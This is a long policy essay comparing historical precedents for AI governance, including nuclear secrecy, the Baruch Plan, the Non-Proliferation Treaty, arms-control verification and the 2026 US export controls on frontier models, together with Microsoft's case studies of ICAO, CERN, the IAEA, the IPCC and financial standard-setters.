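He considers an agency like the IAEA for AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and possible for inspectors to monitor. The agency would have to assure other countries that they could benefit from AI without building their own research infrastructure. He would want the dangers spelled out first, because he doubts that governments will unite against a vague threat, whereas people could picture a nuclear war in detail. He admits in a footnote that the same three traits could describe automated vehicles. Few people would want an international inspectorate for those, so the severity of the harm must matter a great deal, and a row of yes-or-no answers cannot record it.

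Private bodies would set most standards for AI that poses minimal risks, as they do for the internet. Governments would fund promising research that lacks commercial backing and intervene on issues such as privacy and bias.

The difficult case is AI that is both dangerous and easy to make. For this he recommends governance closer to that of genetic engineering, in which trusted organisations help researchers agree on guidelines. His candidates in the United States include the National Academies and the standards agency NIST, and he suggests the World Health Organization as a model for an international body. He warns against aggressive controls like those the US government tried with encryption, because they may damage the economy without stopping the technology.

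### Two models put through the table

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, shows how this works in practice. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, had such strong hacking abilities that the company at first gave it only to selected partners. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Applying Vermeer's traits to the two gives roughly these answers:

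| Trait | Closed frontier model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | Depends on its abilities |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | High to train from scratch, low to copy and adapt |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes for training, unclear for the finished model | Very few |

The frontier model resembles nuclear technology in every row but the last. Training depends on data centres and chips that a government can find and restrict, but the finished product is a file, which Vermeer lists as an important difference from a bomb. If a thief copies the file, the model mostly fits the other column instead. As long as the company keeps the file secure, customers can reach the model only through computers that the company controls or rents, so a government can order the company to cut customers off. None of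 the four traits covers this means of control.

For the open-weight model, the answer on barriers depends on whether "development" means training a new model or modifying a published one. If it means modifying one, and the model is dangerous, the four answers are yes, yes, no and no. These match the answers for encryption on all four traits, and those for genetic engineering on only two. Vermeer still recommends the genetic engineering approach for AI that is dangerous and accessible, because the encryption controls went badly.

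Their failure is a good reason not to repeat them, but it does not show that the alternative would work. The biologists of 1975 were a fairly small group, many of whom depended on public grants, and they worked with cell cultures in laboratories that their institutions could inspect. People who download a model may be anywhere, need no grant and have no professional reputation to lose. Guidelines might still influence the developer who decides whether to publish the weights, but they would have much less influence on everyone who obtains the model afterwards.

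This gap comes partly from the design. Four yes-or-no traits can combine in 16 ways, and four histories can illustrate at most four of them. When a kind of AI has a combination that matches none of the histories, or only a history of failure, policymakers can learn from the comparison what to avoid but little about what to do instead.

### The encryption warning and the withdrawals of June 2026

Vermeer warned policymakers about any rule that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, and about any policy that sets national security against economic strength. Less than two years later, the US government used export law against a finished AI model.

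On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that led to a voluntary program for testing advanced models before release and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on its use by foreigners. A company that cannot check the nationality of every user can obey such a ban only by blocking everyone. The models became available again on 1 July.

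The legal basis was uncertain. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is doubtful that this rule covers answers a model has not yet produced. The government could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

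The order restricted access at once, which one would not expect from Vermeer's warning. It worked because Anthropic had never published the weights, whereas the NSA was trying to contain mathematics that had already appeared in journals and programs that people were copying freely. Vermeer's category of "nonphysical assets" includes both a secret file on one company's servers and a program on a million laptops, but only the program is nearly impossible to recall. His warning therefore applies much better to open-weight models than to closed ones. Even for closed models, 19 days without access is a short test, and it doesn't show whether controls could stop a foreign laboratory from building an equally capable model.

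His concern about the economy looks stronger, though the only evidence so far is forecasts. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, argues that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. American software companies made much the same complaint about encryption in the 1990s. They could eventually point to lost sales, but an interruption of a few weeks is too brief to show up clearly in market shares.

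Trust suffered sooner. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and involved no formal testing or agreed threshold. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether it was acting for safety reasons or punishing a company it disliked. The Center for American Progress, a persistent critic of the administration, makes the same point but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Without published criteria, people who support such powers in principle cannot judge a particular use of them.

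The effect spread to other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had cleared a broad launch. But a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, in a story reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration completed its testing framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the points still unclear in October. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.

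The framework exempts open-weight models made by American companies, as Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* for The Wall Street Journal. The lesson of encryption is that the government should leave alone what it cannot take back, but an open-weight model is a private file until its developer publishes it. Testing before publication is the government's best chance to find a serious danger while someone can still act on it. The exemption therefore gives up control at the one point where the encryption precedent does not apply.

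The free-speech problem could also return. In the 1990s courts considered whether computer code was a form of expression, and their rulings weakened the export controls. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is still unclear whether the same protection covers model weights, and advises building safeguards for speech into any licensing system without waiting for an answer. The older cases may not settle the matter, because source code can explain a method to a human reader, while a list of billions of numbers explains very little.

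### A British commission with eleven cases

Less than three weeks after Vermeer's report, RAND published another comparison in *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024). The British defence and foreign ministries had commissioned this one-month study of how military AI might affect relations between states. The comparison is a small part of the study, in the chapter "Lessons from other domains". Its 11 cases, drawn from existing literature and interviews, are nuclear weapons, missiles, conventional forces, biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, the sea, civil aviation, the internet, social media, cyber and space.

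Each case gets only a few bullet points, so readers have to take most of the history on trust. But the breadth brings in agreements that Vermeer leaves out, including disappointing ones. The largest military powers stayed out of the landmine agreements, and negotiators failed to add a verification system to the biological weapons treaty. By contrast, many regard the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as a success. It set rules for their ships during confrontations and ways to report incidents. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, so they didn't need to agree on what navies were for.

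Black and colleagues mostly recommend that governments start by talking to their adversaries, then build confidence by sharing information and setting up crisis channels, and then agree on norms, perhaps first in small groups. Formal treaties with verification can follow. Like Vermeer, they think software is hard to monitor and that chips, electricity and skilled staff are more promising points of control. Unlike him, they recommend much the same steps for every kind of military AI, which is more useful to a foreign ministry planning negotiations than to a regulator deciding how to treat a particular model.

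They also advise patience, since trust between rivals may take years or decades to build. Their nuclear example only partly supports this advice. By their own account, American and Soviet talks in the 1950s achieved little, and it took the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war, to bring about the partial ban on nuclear tests a year later. The earlier talks may still have made the ban easier to reach.

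## Histories of a single technology: the nuclear studies from GovAI, MIRI and RAND

Researchers working for GovAI, MIRI and RAND have written whole reports on a single technology, and sometimes on one diplomatic plan or one physicist, whereas Black and colleagues surveyed many cases briefly. The researchers follow the episode through time, using documents and the work of historians, and then ask what it suggests for AI. Their reports describe what officials knew when they made a decision and which options they rejected, details that Vermeer's yes-or-no traits cannot record. The drawback is that the episode has no close comparison. The atomic negotiations of 1946 failed, and researchers cannot test whether a different plan or a different Soviet leader would have changed the outcome.

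### Szilárd's attempt to keep fission secret

People interested in the future of AI used to cite Leó Szilárd as someone who had foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk. MIRI wanted to know whether the story was true. Grace read primary and secondary sources, conducted two interviews and wrote a 72-page report. In its summary, MIRI lists five conclusions and warns that nobody had independently vetted them.

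In 1933 Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atomic reaction sets off more than one other, and correctly predicted that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any existing one. He secretly patented the idea in 1934. In her *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, a historian of nuclear secrecy, Grace asked how a patent could have helped, since patents usually make inventions public. The patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, and Grace could not establish which of these Szilárd had intended.

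He got further by persuading colleagues not to publish. After German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, several physicists held back sensitive results at his request. The effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused to suppress a paper on how many neutrons fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Grace concludes that Joliot-Curie's paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programs.

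She thinks Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but the delay may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind the United States for other reasons. She is also doubtful about his best-known success, the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. The letter led to a government committee, but the committee does not appear to be why American work later sped up.

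Grace's five conclusions include no advice for AI developers, but the case suggests a limit on voluntary secrecy. Secrecy needed the agreement of every laboratory that could make the discovery, and Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to end it. No one can say what secrecy would have achieved if he had agreed, because at least two other physicists had thought of the chain reaction within days of hearing about fission.

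### Soviet spies and the length of a lead

GovAI's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) follows the work from Szilárd's idea to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It relies mainly on published histories, especially two books by Richard Rhodes. Ord calls the episode "something of a natural experiment" because the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all worked on a bomb during the war.

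This lets him make some comparisons within a single history. For example, British and German scientists both measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out for reactors. The Americans told the British about the mistake, but nobody told the Germans, who came to depend on a single supply of heavy water that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But the five programs were not independent trials, since the British practically merged theirs with the American one and the Soviets copied from both.

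The Soviets copied extensively from the British and American bomb programs. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's main study of the bomb, at about the time American scientists first saw the same work. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team, later supplied detailed plans of a plutonium bomb. One Soviet estimate put the copied material at 10,000 typed pages in total. Ord reports a common estimate that it saved the Soviet program one to two years.

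Ord draws from this his main warning about AI, that developers must work on safety alongside the rest of their research. Some people have suggested that developers could instead make AI more powerful first and work on safety just before it reaches general intelligence. Ord argues that even if a developer matched the security of Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving almost no time for safety work.

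Judging by his own dates, secrecy worked better than this. Even with excellent spies, the Soviets needed four years to catch up, because they also had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. Scientific work accounted for only about 8% of the cost of the American project. A laboratory that steals the ideas behind a new AI model will likewise need chips and data centres to train it, unless it also steals the finished model.

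Ord also raises the objection that Soviet spying may have been exceptionally successful. No other power spied nearly as well. The Soviets could recruit communist sympathisers, and because they were wartime allies, their agents did not think they were helping an enemy. He guesses that spying will remain highly effective anyway, but one success is weak evidence for that. His advice still holds despite these doubts, because a developer cannot know how long its lead will last and may be tempted to spend that time extending it.

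He found that secrecy can also weaken safety by preventing outside review. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that it could not, but wartime secrecy meant that no outsider could review the work, and the people checking it had strong reasons to want the project to continue. Their conclusion was correct, but in 1954 American scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to a hydrogen bomb test, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

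Ord suggests that the wartime project could have told one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to analyse the danger independently. Neither step would have revealed anything to Germany. An AI company that refuses to show a model to outsiders could set up the same kinds of teams internally.

### Did secrecy help or harm?

Secrecy looks worse in the years after the war, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) cover in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, decided who could know what. From late 1945 he usually told people that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Hardly anyone could check his reasoning, because part of his confidence came from a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had estimated in 1944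 that other countries could catch up within four years, but the secrecy rules made it hard for them to argue their case.

The table shows how much the results depended on what people hid and from whom.

| Secret | Who kept it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The suitability of graphite for reactors | The physicist Enrico Fermi, at Szilárd's urging | Germany relied on heavy water; Ord thinks the secrecy probably contributed, but the Germans also overlooked accurate Soviet figures in a prominent journal |
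| A route to a plutonium bomb, 1940 | The physicist Louis Turner, at Szilárd's request | The Soviets learned of plutonium from spies in 1943 |
| The design of the plutonium bomb | The Manhattan Project | Fuchs gave the Soviets very detailed information in October 1945 |
| The number of American bombs | The US military, even from its own planners | A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs; by the end of the year the country had about seven |

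The two GovAI studies disagree about how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviet bomb project. The US government published the report, an official account of how its scientists had made the bomb, in August 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it especially helpful and note that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use, because Soviet spies had already reported most of what it contained. Both studies describe the same blunder, in which Groves had a passage from the first edition removed from the second. The passage mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" that could stop a reactor, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions saw that it mattered.

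The wider disagreement arises partly because the researchers ask different questions. Grace and Ord mostly ask whether secrecy slowed a rival, and conclude that it probably did, a little. Zaidi and Dafoe ask how secrecy affected the government that kept the secrets, and find that it made American policy worse. These findings can all be right. The studies are also not fully independent. Ord cites Grace's report and thanks her for her comments, while Zaidi and Dafoe thank Ord and Jason Matheny, the client for the Belfer study.

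For AI, the history supports hiding a few specific results that rivals are unlikely to find themselves, but gives much less support to hiding a program's size and progress from the officials who have to plan around it. Zaidi and Dafoe advise any government that extends secrecy to build in counterweights and to include technical experts in the main strategic decisions. They acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps cooperation, as when President Nixon approached China without the knowledge of a public that might have punished him for trying.

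### The Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe's study is mainly about the American proposal of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control, though secrecy is one of its themes. They chose the proposal because influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on the bomb.

The proposal began as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted. Its drafters did not believe that inspections alone could work. They wanted a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium mines and carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could run power stations on fuel that the agency had treated to make it unusable in bombs, though this treatment later proved technically impossible. The agency would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain too much if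 the scheme collapsed.

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position at the UN. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the earlier report had relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment for violations, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters. His plan left mining to private companies. It would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

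The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with his own plan. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Americans refused to disarm first. When the UN's atomic commission voted on Baruch's plan in December, ten members supported it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

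#### Why it was thinkable

At most other times, no government would have considered a UN agency that owned the world's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe think the bomb changed this, because many people expected the next major war to destroy whole cities. Two world wars in one lifetime had also discredited ordinary diplomacy, and governments were already founding new bodies such as the UN. The atomic scientists were suddenly famous, and about 30 of them went to Washington in late 1945 to lobby.

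Some of the support was cynical. Officials who cared mainly about American power backed negotiations because the public liked them and the United States could blame the Soviet Union if they failed. This support faded after news of Soviet atomic spies alarmed the public in February 1946, and by the middle of the year the administration had lost hope and was continuing the talks for propaganda.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that people who want strong international rules for a new technology should build a coalition with varied motives, expect some members to drop out, and give technical experts a central part in drafting. They also suggest looking for allies among officials who are about to leave office. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest case for international control just before he retired, when he risked little by doing so.

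#### Why it failed

In their view the failure was "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to prevent an agreement. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years, so saw no urgent need for a deal.

Even well-meaning negotiators would have struggled to agree on the order of the steps, because whoever revealed or gave up something first would be exposed if the other side then pulled out. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe also find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming a mortal threat to the Soviet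 Union.

They conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength. They also warn that the episode is a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that they had far less historical work to draw on for Soviet policy than for American policy. This gap weakens their claim about causes, since much of the case that no deal was possible depends on what Stalin would have accepted.

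### From one failure to advice on AI treaties

Many people have drawn lessons from the plan's failure. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, from a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes it to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and recommends making that loss easier to accept in agreements on AI. An argument of this kind needs roughly the following steps:

1. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under a strong international authority, and the Soviet Union did not accept.
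2. The Soviet Union refused because it would have lost too much sovereignty.
3. A plan that demanded less would have had a better chance.
4. Governments will react to an AI treaty much as they did to this one.
5. An AI treaty should therefore demand less sovereignty, or make the loss easier to accept.

The documents support the first step. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could have learned what the Soviets had and then withdrawn, still holding its bombs. But neither government was negotiating in earnest by mid-1946, so the talks offer little evidence of how a state would respond to a sincere offer.

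The second step is only partly right. Stalin's dislike of inspectors fits it, but he also wanted a bomb of his own and distrusted a UN that the United States and its allies dominated. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that several causes were each sufficient, removing one of them would not have prevented the failure, so it is hard to learn from it which clause of a treaty to rewrite.

Nobody can observe the third step, but Gromyko's plan comes close to testing it. He asked states to give up much less control over their own affairs, and the Americans still rejected his plan because they would have had to disarm first, so demanding less sovereignty was clearly not enough. Later agreements with narrower aims succeeded, which supports the argument, but they are different cases.

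On the fourth step, Zaidi and Dafoe list some differences that should make agreement easier than in 1946 and others that should make it harder. In 2021 they thought the great powers had less starkly opposed interests and knew far more about each other. But the dangers of AI are harder to picture, and no event like Hiroshima has demonstrated them. Their list does not show which differences matter more.

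The advice in the fifth step may still be good, but the Baruch Plan alone cannot show that it is. Other writers have used the same failure for different purposes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a US congressional study from the 1970s, presented the reasons for the failure as useful preparation for talks on limiting missiles. In the blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei draws the lesson that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly, but is unsure which lessons matter most. Guerreschi, who leads a coalition of NGOs, treats the plan as a model and wants the United States and China to sign an AI treaty inspired by it.

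A single case is better at refuting sweeping claims. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and discussed giving it up, which is evidence against the claim that no government with a monopoly on a powerful weapon would do so. A case can also reveal problems that would exist whatever the outcome. Two rivals with unequal programs must decide who discloses first, and negotiators on AI would face that question even if the Baruch Plan had succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend using their history this way, by studying how people formed beliefs and made decisions rather than treating the final result as the main evidence.

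### Setting a success beside the failure

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND reduced the problem of drawing lessons from a single case by studying why the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed and why the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded. Both dealt with nuclear technology, and the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in each case, so rivalry alone cannot explain why the Baruch Plan failed.

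The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty differed in who had to give something up. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have lost its monopoly and the Soviet Union its chance to build a bomb. By the 1960s both had large arsenals, and the treaty let them and three other states keep their weapons while the other signatories promised not to acquire any. The superpowers also both worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites an American forecast that eight more states might have them by 1973, and describes a tacit partnership between the two governments to prevent this.

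The states without weapons needed reasons to accept such an unequal bargain. They feared, among other things, that inspections would hold back their nuclear industries, so the nuclear powers volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection. Inspectors had to check only the facilities that a country declared, a much smaller demand than international ownership of every uranium mine. Almost every state without nuclear weapons eventually joined, although four countries built weapons outside the treaty.

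So much changed between 1946 and 1968 that two cases cannot show which change was decisive. By 1968 Stalin was dead, the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and inspectors had years of practice at research reactors. But comparing the cases does correct the lesson about sovereignty, because most countries accepted foreign inspectors once the terms were tolerable.

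For AI, the contrast suggests that leading states will find it easier to restrict others than to restrict themselves. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds that non-proliferation combined with norms on use is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful technologies with military implications. This option is useful if the main danger comes from AI spreading to more states or to terrorists, but a treaty modelled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty would do little to reduce danger from the leading countries' most advanced systems.

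### Could inspectors check an AI treaty?

Any such treaty would need a way to detect cheating, and the record of nuclear verification extends over half a century. Baker (2023) examined that record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, though the views are his own. He used treaty texts, a textbook on inspections, official histories and the recollections of an American chief negotiator.

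He distinguishes three kinds of agreement. In treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, states report their nuclear material and international inspectors count, weigh and film it. In the US-Moscow agreements to limit missiles, each side watched the other by satellite and, from 1987, sent inspectors. For test bans, a network of about 300 sensor stations monitors for explosions and samples the air, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

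Baker found no known major failure by the strongest widely used system in each group, though weaker systems did fail. International inspectors originally concentrated on the sites that states had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb through a secret program, partly in buildings next to the ones they were visiting. Other countries learned of the program only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors then gained wider powers, but each state had to ratify them separately, which took years.

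The clean record of the strongest systems offers limited reassurance, because few states have tried to cheat under them. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons program while subject to the wider inspection powers, and inspectors found undeclared activity there. The lack of other attempts may mean that inspections deter cheating, or that the states most likely to cheat never accepted the wider powers.

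#### From missiles to chips

Baker limits his argument about AI to models trained on thousands of specialised chips. Like Black and colleagues, he considers chips easier to track than software. Each chip could have a built-in mechanism, such as a record of its activity that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said and that the mechanisms were intact, then use the mechanisms to find out whether anyone had broken the rules on training.

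For each likely objection, he asks whether states accepted something comparable in the nuclear case. On secrecy, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under a 2010 treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. On cost, his rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. On the lack of legal precedent, he notes that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one.

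This history also qualifies Zaidi and Dafoe's pessimism about inspection. They could imagine no monitoring that both sides would have accepted in 1946, but in 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to let American inspectors into its missile sites. By then both countries could retaliate against an attack, so inspection was less dangerous to the Soviet Union than it had been in 1946, when it had no bomb.

Baker attaches two conditions: engineers must first develop ways of checking chips that are secure, affordable and protective of private data, and governments should set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they can expand quickly. Most of the technical difficulty is in the first condition, and nuclear history cannot show that engineers will meet it. The argument also has a logical gap, because Baker calls a problem manageable if at least one nuclear system overcame something as hard,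 but an AI treaty would have to overcome all the problems at once. He concedes that governments are probably less willing to pay for strict checks on AI, since they treat its dangers as a lower priority.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds the objection that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements any trained expert can repeat, whereas researchers have no comparable way to detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. How serious this problem is depends on the rule being checked. Inspectors could verify a limit on the number of chips in a training run without knowing anything about the resulting model. But to enforce one of Baker's own examples, a rule that training must stop when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, they would need a test that rival governments trusted. Baker's later paper with Kulp and three others,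 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), proposes six layers of verification and covers the use of AI as well as its development.

Researchers can also get around the limits of a single history by comparing many treaties. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, compared inspection regimes using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, and expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing models. Comparing so many mechanisms shows which features are common and which are peculiar to nuclear weapons. But a database of treaties leaves out plans that were never agreed, such as Baruch's.

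### The space race as a contrast

These nuclear histories all concern a technology that governments feared, but GovAI also published a 2022 paper by Joslyn Barnhart on prestige as a motive for technological competition, which draws on the space race. In April 1961, days after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit, President Kennedy asked his vice president to find a space project with dramatic results that the United States could win. Landing on the Moon had little direct military value, but people around the world would see it.

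Better inspections would not have slowed the Moon race, since neither side was mainly worried that the other would land there in secret. If governments pursue AI partly for prestige, an agreement that only reassures them about hidden weapons will not address that motive. Sharing the credit might do more, but it is hard to arrange. In a speech to the UN in September 1963, Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon. The Soviet government did not take up the offer, and Congress soon barred spending on such a trip without its consent. Yet in 1967, while the race continued, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons from orbit.

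## Cases written by outside experts for Microsoft: international institutions and safety testing

In the nuclear studies, the researchers who wrote the history also drew its lessons for AI. Microsoft separated these tasks. In each of its two programs, it chose the fields, invited specialists to a workshop, published their signed case studies, and wrote its own account of what the cases mean for AI. Readers can therefore compare Microsoft's synthesis with the specialists' conclusions, which sometimes differ.

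### What Microsoft discloses

Microsoft names the authors and publishes their work, but it gives few details of the terms. In the foreword to *Global Governance* (2024), the book from the first program, and on the web pages for the second, the company does not say whether it paid the authors, could ask for changes to their drafts, or had anyone review the chapters. Microsoft calls the authors "independent academic and industry experts" on the page for the second program's white paper, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. That suggests they do not work for Microsoft but leaves open whether Microsoft paid them.

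The book seems to have been lightly edited. One chapter dates the Chernobyl accident to 1996 instead of 1986, and another dates UN Security Council sanctions on North Korea to 1996 instead of 2006. Neither error affects an argument, but a peer reviewer would probably have caught them. The chapters also criticise the institutions they describe, sometimes severely, so if Microsoft had the power to soften the criticism, it does not seem to have used it much.

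### The five cases of 2024

David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, two aviation lawyers, explain how ICAO makes a safety standard. Its 36-state Council refers a problem to a 19-member commission, which passes it to one of 17 technical panels. Experts on the panel draft the standard, two-thirds of the Council must approve it, and it takes effect unless a majority of the 193 member states object. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft or punish a state that ignores the standard, so countries with valuable markets enforce it instead. In May 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico did not meet ICAO standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding American routes, a restriction that lasted until September 2023.

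Heffernan and Schwartz conclude that this arrangement works well for safety, where members want much the same thing, and poorly for trade, security and carbon emissions, where their interests differ. A country with a large market could use the same method on AI by shutting out developers whose home governments do not apply agreed standards. This would be harder to enforce than in aviation, because anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad, whereas an airliner has to land at an airport where officials can turn it away.

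Christopher Llewellyn Smith wrote about CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where he was once director general. Its 23 member states share the cost of machines that none of them could afford alone, and more than 13,000 physicists use them. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Llewellyn Smith credits its success to the flexibility of that convention and to the members' trust in the laboratory's technical judgement. The members have ordered only one major review of its management. By contrast, historians partly blame almost constant official reviews for the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider, an American rival.

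He is careful about applying this to AI. An organisation that governs AI would presumably not need equipment that takes decades to build, so he suggests attaching it to an existing body to let it start quickly. Companies could join as observers or associates, because making them full members alongside states would raise problems that CERN never had to solve.

Trevor Findlay's chapter on the IAEA begins with President Eisenhower's failed 1953 proposal for an agency that would collect nuclear material from advanced countries and hand it out for peaceful use. Hardly any country needed such a store once the superpowers began supplying others directly, and the agency became an inspectorate. Findlay thinks it works because states accept inspections in return for help with nuclear technology. The agency's work on nuclear accidents and terrorism relies on voluntary standards, which he finds tend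 to be only as strict as the least willing states will accept. Its regular budget is about $420 million a year and has not grown in real terms since 1985.

Findlay advises the designers of an AI agency not to divide states permanently into "haves" and "have nots", as the nuclear system does, and not to let one holdout block everything. He would also include industry from the start. He offers the International Labour Organization, where employers and trade unions are represented alongside governments, as one model.

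Two senior IPCC authors, Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona, wrote the chapter on the panel. The IPCC doesn't pay the scientists who write its reports, and they work on them mostly in their spare time. For the latest volume on the effects of climate change, they cited 34,000 articles and answered 62,000 review comments. Governments then approve the summary sentence by sentence. This makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but it also lets governments weaken them, and the panel avoids blaming particular countries or oil companies. Yearly greenhouse gas emissions rose from the equivalent of about 38 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 1988, when the UN created the panel, to almost 55 billion in 2022. Liverman and Sokona therefore want any similar body for AI to speed up solutions as well as add to knowledge.

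Christina Parajon Skinner, a law professor, covers the bodies that coordinate financial rules. The Basel Committee sets standards for how much capital banks should hold, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) looks for threats to the whole financial system, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering. None of them can make law, so officials agree on standards, take them home for their governments to enact, and publicly review one another's progress. Skinner calls the lessons "somewhat mixed". The system is fairly good at coordinating ideas, but unelected officials run it with limited transparency, and its legitimacy problem will get worse as its tasks expand.

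### Which institution, or which functions?

Microsoft decided after its workshop that each of these institutions does something AI will also need. It therefore rejected the question of which one AI policy should copy, which people had debated for much of 2023. Instead, it identified four governance functions, which are tasks that one can consider separately from the institutions that perform them. These functions are meant to produce three outcomes: control of the most serious cross-border risks, compatible national rules ("regulatory interoperability"), and wide access to AI and its benefits ("inclusive progress").

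Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues had already taken this approach in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published in July 2023, three months before the workshop. It started with tasks that might need international action and grouped them into four possible bodies. Ho worked at Google DeepMind, and co-authors Barnhart and Dafoe also wrote histories for GovAI. A UN advisory body also listed functions in an interim report in December 2023. Natasha Crampton, who runs Microsoft's responsible AI work, was a member of the body in her personal capacity.

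| Microsoft's function | Precedents Microsoft gives | Closest body in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and manage global risks | IAEA, FSB | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Set common standards and help countries apply them | ICAO, IAEA, Basel Committee, FSB, FATF | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Build scientific consensus | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Widen access to resources | CERN, IAEA | Frontier AI Collaborative |
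| No equivalent | None | AI Safety Project |

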